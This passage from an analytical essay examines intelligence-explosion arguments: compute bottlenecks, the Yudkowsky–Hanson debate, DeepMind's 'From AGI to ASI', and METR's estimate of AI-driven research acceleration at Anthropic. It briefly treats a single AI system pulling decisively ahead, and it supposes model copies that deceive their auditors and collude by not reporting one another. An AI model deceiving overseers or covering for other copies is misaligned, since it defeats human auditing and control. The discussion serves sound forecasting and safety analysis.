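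His objections are strongest against the claim he sets out to refute, that a long period of accelerating growth will make machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. They are much weaker against the claim that research will become ten times as fast for a few years, since even his example of a bottleneck allows a tenfold speedup.

### Compute bottlenecks

The most discussed bottleneck is computing power for experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a million brilliant researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other possible bottlenecks, including human labour and computing power for running AI researchers or training the final model.

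How much a shortage of computing matters depends on how well researchers can substitute for it, for example by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress. At σ = 0, the two are useful only in a fixed ratio, like left and right shoes.

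Suppose a laboratory gives labour and computing equal weight, and AI multiplies its research labour by 100 while its computing stays the same. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2, total research effort grows about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it not quite doubles, and even a millionfold increase in labour would not double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when better software could produce explosive growth with a fixed amount of computing. If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β, as in the standard model. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas must get easier to find as AI improves. They consider this fairly implausible, partly because progress would then already explode with only human researchers.

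Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations, one per company per year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Researchers' pay rose sharply during that time compared with the price of computing. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, this suggests that computing can replace researchers. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible.

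They then measured computing by how many experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the best models. Each such experiment needed more computing as the largest models grew. With this measure, σ came out at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero implies that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

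Data from the same companies and years can support opposite forecasts, depending on whether one counts raw computing or large experiments. Computing gets cheaper as chip prices fall, but a large experiment can still become more expensive if its size grows faster than those prices fall.

Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if the ratio changed much over time, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The first estimate also depends on how they calculated the price of computing. With another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

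Researchers might find ways round the bottleneck. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that they could learn more from small experiments, make experiments more efficient, or choose methods that need less computing. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full one, a company can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage only raises the limit on progress. To keep an explosion going with the same computers, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. More efficient software might not help either, if developers use the savings to build better models and the next large experiment needs as much computing as the last.

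Direct observation inside companies may eventually be more informative than 27 data points. METR's study of Anthropic estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the study found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns so far. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how closely METR looked at computing. A bottleneck that can't be seen at twice the normal speed might also become decisive at twenty times, because research labour would then have grown much further ahead of the supply of computing.

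## Self-improvement by one system and by a society of systems

A society can improve itself, as a single system can, and it can do so quickly. Intelligence could therefore explode even if it is social, although many people who think it is social conclude that it cannot. Years before the current AI boom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI would take off inside one system or across a whole economy. Both expected change to become far faster than people are used to.

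### The Yudkowsky–Hanson debate

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much an AI system would gain by using its abilities to improve those same abilities. He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. If each neutron leads to k new ones on average, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows exponentially when k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

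Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium, but he uses k to sort opinions about AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing, so self-improvement soon peters out.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI gradually speeds up economic growth, but no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** One system gets such large returns from improving itself that it leaves everyone else behind.

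Yudkowsky holds the explosion view. He attributes something like the combustion view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On the combustion view, progress comes from many innovations that people and machines sell to one another or copy.

Even under combustion, Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. If machines did the research behind that growth, most people would probably call it an intelligence explosion. The two men therefore disagreed more about where explosive growth would happen than about whether it could.

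Yudkowsky's main evidence is that human evolution did not slow down as brains improved. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". At most it shows that better brains did not become exponentially harder for natural selection to produce. Engineers may run into different difficulties.

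He also considers delays. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor came out late, and without them the reaction would have died away. If k had been 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that could improve by rewriting its software would not have to wait for a new chip factory, so its generation time would be shorter.

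Neither side needs a special definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky usually defines it as efficient cross-domain optimisation, but for this question he simply points to whatever in the brain lets people play chess, price bonds and invent guns. He warns against definitions that seem to settle the matter by themselves, because "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality." Mahoney, for example, defined self-improvement as an increase in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated system, which can grow only as the logarithm of time. The mathematics may be right, but a program could design much better chips without improving itself in that sense. Likewise, defining intelligence as social does not show that a solitary machine could not design better chips.

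### When does one system pull ahead?

Yudkowsky explains that knowledge crosses borders, which stops the most advanced country from getting further and further ahead even if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. When he was writing, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. Chimpanzees, by contrast, could not import the genes that improved human brains, so they fell further behind.

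The result therefore depends on how quickly improvements spread compared with how quickly they build up. Suppose that two AI projects follow the same exponential path, but one is some time behind. The leader's advantage is then

2<sup>delay ÷ doubling time</sup>

If ability doubles every year, a project that is a week ahead is only about 1% more capable than its rivals. With monthly doubling it is 17% more capable. With daily doubling it is 128 times as capable, and may be able to stop its rivals from catching up. A longer lead can also produce a large advantage when growth is slower. If ability doubles every month and the leader keeps its methods secret for a year, it will be about 4,000 times as capable as its rivals.

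Yudkowsky lists other conditions that favour a single winner. Only a few projects would be in the lead, they would keep their research secret, and their systems would be too different to exchange improvements. Progress would spread more evenly if AI systems were similar and their owners earned more by selling improvements than by keeping them to themselves. Similarly, Stephen King does better by selling a new novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by being the only one to read it.

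In 2013 Yudkowsky still leaned towards a single system, mainly because he expected the returns to self-improvement to be very large. But he had moved some way towards Hanson's view after noticing that chess programs improved faster once programmers began to share their code. He also thought that policy might decide the outcome, for example if governments gave one careful project enough money and computing power to stay ahead.

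Current AI development fits neither picture neatly. The leading companies are secretive. When Anthropic redacted METR's study of its research, it said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That suggests Anthropic's methods would work elsewhere, as Hanson's picture requires, but also that Anthropic is trying to stop them from spreading. But so far no company seems to have pulled far ahead of its rivals. *From AGI to ASI* notes, for instance, that in 2026 AI systems from both OpenAI and Anthropic produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in computer science.

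Even if many AI systems shared in an intelligence explosion, people could be excluded from it. Nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain, so Yudkowsky compares people in such a world to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. The AI systems would trade improvements with one another, and people would benefit only if some of the systems had the goal of helping them.

### From social leaps to a plural future

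In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas reach a conclusion closer to Hanson's, but they argue more from the history of intelligence than from economics.

1. Earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, joined individuals into larger units without upgrading their brains.
2. AI continues the series, because language models learn from what people have written for one another, and reasoning models hold something like a debate with themselves.
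3. The next leap will therefore be social too, and will involve billions of people and even more AI agents.
4. A single mind that improves itself until it dominates everything is therefore unlikely.
5. Policies meant to prevent such a mind are aimed at a technology that may never exist. People should instead design the institutions in which humans and AI agents will work together.

To illustrate the first step, they describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts. He did not understand what the accounts did for the economy as a whole, so the system was in practice more intelligent than he was.

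The evidence on cumulative culture supports much of the first step, but Kim and colleagues' experiments give weaker support to the claim of inner debate. The third step applies a pattern seen in creatures that could not redesign their brains to machines whose designers can change almost anything about them.

The fourth step has a separate problem, because a leap can be social and still produce a dominant power. Humans are highly social, and they dominate chimpanzees. A state contains millions of people who disagree with one another, but it can still fight a war as a single actor. Evans and colleagues themselves mention that corporations and states act with a collective agency that no member fully controls. An AI company might likewise contain a huge society of agents and look to outsiders like one very powerful organisation.

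They could answer that societies are at least harder to take over than a single mind, because members can object and form rival groups. That is often true of human societies, but for AI agents it would depend on how alike they were and who controlled them. We can't learn either from the history of writing and bureaucracy.

The policy conclusion doesn't follow from the fourth step alone, even if that step is right. A small chance that one system would take control might justify some effort to prevent it, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. Many precautions, such as protecting models from theft or requiring companies to report how fast their AI is improving, would also be useful whether the danger came from one mind or many.

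Evans and colleagues instead propose "institutional alignment", which could be valuable in either case. Agents would fill defined roles and check one another, much as a court works because judges, lawyers and juries have known duties, whoever holds those roles. For instance, a labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring program for bias, and a court's AI might check the labour department's. Evans and colleagues think this would work better for billions of agents than having people correct each model during training, which they compare to a parent correcting a child. But the labour department's AI would be a poor check on the company's if both were copies of the same model with the same blind spots.

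### A million copies of one model

Evans and colleagues point out that an AI agent can copy itself, give each copy part of a problem, and then combine the results. They treat this as a society that forms and dissolves as needed, but it could also be described as one agent thinking about several things at once.

For research, it matters most whether the copies make different mistakes. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 60% chance of spotting a flaw in an experiment. If their chances are independent, all ten will miss only about one flaw in 10,000. If they are identical copies that always reach the same judgement, they will all miss 40% of flaws, and adding a thousand more copies will not help. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since their users can give them different instructions and evidence.

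Sharing memory makes copies of a model more alike. *From AGI to ASI* explains that the copies can exchange both their findings and the adjustments that training would make to each of them. This spreads both discoveries and mistaken assumptions very quickly. The report leaves open how much more the copies can achieve as a group than separately. It adds that the members of current AI teams often differ only in their instructions, so these teams gain mostly from working in parallel.

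Whether the copies would ever act against one another matters more for human control. If one copy finds a way to deceive the people who audit it, others that share its goals may have no reason to report it, even if they debate mathematics with one another. In that respect, a million copies could be a single agent while meeting any reasonable definition of a society.

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups, so a data centre full of cooperating copies could undergo the local intelligence explosion he describes. Evans and colleagues could call the same data centre a society. That part of their disagreement is about terminology. Good similarly thought it a matter of definition whether closely linked machines were one machine or several.

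They would still disagree if large groups of AI systems tended to break up into factions. In human organisations, people can exchange only so much information, so managers must delegate, and departments develop aims of their own. Yudkowsky doubts that all large minds must split up like this. He notes that the cells of a brain share one genome and many insect colonies share a common genetic interest, and neither seems to suffer from human-style conflicts between groups. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that an AI chief executive might almost literally be able to talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. Human bureaucracies may therefore be a poor guide to how AI organisations would behave.

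### Google DeepMind's "From AGI to ASI"

The strongest objection to Good's argument from the collective claim is that he compared his machine with a single person. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, avoids this by comparing superintelligence with large organisations. It uses AGI to mean a system roughly as capable as a median human at most mental tasks, and requires an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity.

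The report compares an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, using the technology of 2010. The ASI would reliably do better, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, it would outdo 200,000 person-years of skilled work in about a year. The report limits the experts to 2010 technology because otherwise they could build an ASI and let it solve the problem.

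The definition is informal, but it is based on the Legg–Hutter idea of performance across many tasks. It doesn't require consciousness or membership in a community, and it allows one ASI to consist of millions of copies. Bostrom's definition excludes organisations, whereas the standard in the DeepMind report is high enough that it doesn't need a rule for what counts as a single intellect.

It describes three ways in which AI could improve itself, each with a parallel in human history.

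**Genetic self-improvement** changes the design of AI systems, including their code and chips. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for better programs, found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved circuits for chips that went into production. AI systems run on such chips, and much of their computation is matrix multiplication, so improvements like these can help later systems.

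**Memetic self-improvement** adds to what a system knows without changing its design. AlphaZero improved this way, by learning from the results of its own searches. People do something similar when they write textbooks for the next generation.

**Cooperative self-improvement** comes from specialisation. The report gives the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days hunting or farming, even with every relevant book available. Specialists produce more with the same resources, and a group can use the surplus to support more members and further specialisation. This differs from just adding workers, because each round of savings frees resources for the next. The report gives no clear case of AI systems doing this yet and leaves open how important it will be.

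Only cooperative self-improvement needs more than one agent, and copies of a single model might be enough to provide them. The distinction between genetic and cooperative self-improvement also weakens the historical argument for a plural future. Developers can change an AI system's code in minutes, so genetic improvement might play a much larger part for AI than it did for people.

The report also gives a reason why an explosion might be *more* likely if intelligence is social. AI systems learn mainly from human concepts and may be unable to form new ones from raw data, which could leave each system at around the human level. But engineers could still run more systems, run them faster and organise them better. The report estimates that hardware improvements, investment and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power by about 10 each year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, rounded down).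 If that continued for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies for every one they run today. If human intelligence belongs mostly to groups, such a population might far surpass humanity even if none of its members were a genius.

That would require the copies to do more than repeat one another's work. They would also need a reliable way to tell good results from bad ones, since a million agents without one would face much the same problem as a single agent. The report calls this the evaluation problem and considers it one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement, because nobody knows how to grade superhuman work across many fields as fast as AI could produce it.

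### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The self-improvement loop currently includes both people and machines. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that people at the leading companies still chose research goals, checked results and oversaw the computers. Anthropic said that its Claude models were already helping build their successors and might soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

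The amount of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much research it does. Thomas Kwa of METR considers what happens if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute. If researchers used to spend half their time on that other work, even instant coding could at most double their useful output. A company whose code output had risen tenfold would then have to be writing more code for each result, or have found a way round the bottleneck.

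Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's attempt to measure the pace of progress more directly. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

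The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

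METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

"Intelligence" here means performance on well-specified tasks, most of which have clear answers. The index might miss a lack of judgement on open-ended projects, and it provides little information about social skill. But for self-improvement, the rate of progress matters more than the scores. *What Improves, Who Drives It* distinguishes a system from its "improver", the process that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. A developer can keep producing better systems even if its improver never gets better. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic's improver, which consists of staff,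 AI systems and computers, has become faster. This is some evidence of a feedback loop, though one acceleration doesn't show that each gain will bring another of the same size.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises as two conditions: progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating research. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it already has. On METR's central figures, AI's own contribution is somewhat less than a doubling, so whether Anthropic has met the threshold depends partly on how strictly one reads the second condition.

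These results don't settle the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. The acceleration came from people and AI systems working together, as Evans and colleagues would expect. But METR measured it inside one company that kept many of its methods secret, and secrecy is one of Yudkowsky's conditions for a local explosion.

### Better methods or more computing?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so it measures skill at prediction and not the ability to achieve goals.

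Kaplan says that in recent years better algorithms have improved models' capabilities more than extra computing has. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, quotes another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. Some of those models were the most capable in the world when they came out.

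This makes a software-driven explosion more plausible, because AI researchers can invent better algorithms but cannot simply produce more chips. Computing still matters, since people discover algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

It also affects whether one company could pull ahead. A rival can't copy a data centre quickly, but it can use a better algorithm as soon as it learns how the algorithm works. Progress that depends on methods will therefore spread quickly if the methods leak, and slowly if companies keep both the methods and the resulting models to themselves. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released, and the November model scored well above the best released one.

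### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

METR's estimate had a large effect on forecasts. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported only slightly shorter timelines than before (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

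The forecasters define a Superhuman AI Researcher as a system so capable that a company with it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without any AI. The definition covers a single profession and compares AI with a team, so a large group of copies could satisfy it. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That level of ability is much closer to Bostrom's superintelligence and would include social skill.

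From METR's figures, they infer that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be at the historical rate. This is what one gets by attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2<sup>0.8</sup> is about 1.7. They then estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
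| Extending the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Using only those runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods don't allow for AI speeding up progress further, so they could be too cautious. But the agreement among the four methods is less impressive than it looks, because they rely heavily on evidence about one company. The same calculation gives a speed-up of only about 1.3 if we use METR's lower figure of 1.4 instead of 2.

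The February date is especially uncertain. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Either something very unlikely happened or the model was wrong, in which case its forecast for the next few months may also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusions.

### What AI researchers expect

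Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although many doubted that growth would be explosive.

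Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors, and both claims could be true. In 11 interviews, researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Of the 25 researchers, 15 distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

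Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the numbers don't show what AI researchers in general believe. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

The researchers were given a definition of an intelligence explosion, but were not asked to define intelligence. The explosion meant AI developing better AI, "faster and better than the last time", with exponential growth in capabilities and eventually no need for human intervention. By that definition, a permanent partnership between people and machines would not be an intelligence explosion, however fast it progressed. Evans and colleagues expect humans to stay involved, yet say that the explosion is already here. Someone could therefore agree with Evans and colleagues about what is happening in AI laboratories and still tell Field that no intelligence explosion had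 begun.

The interviewees also discussed whether one developer could pull ahead. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer about AI that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep it for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release it. One reason to keep it was that selling it would help competitors. But several doubted that a company could stay ahead for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals often make the same discoveries on their own.
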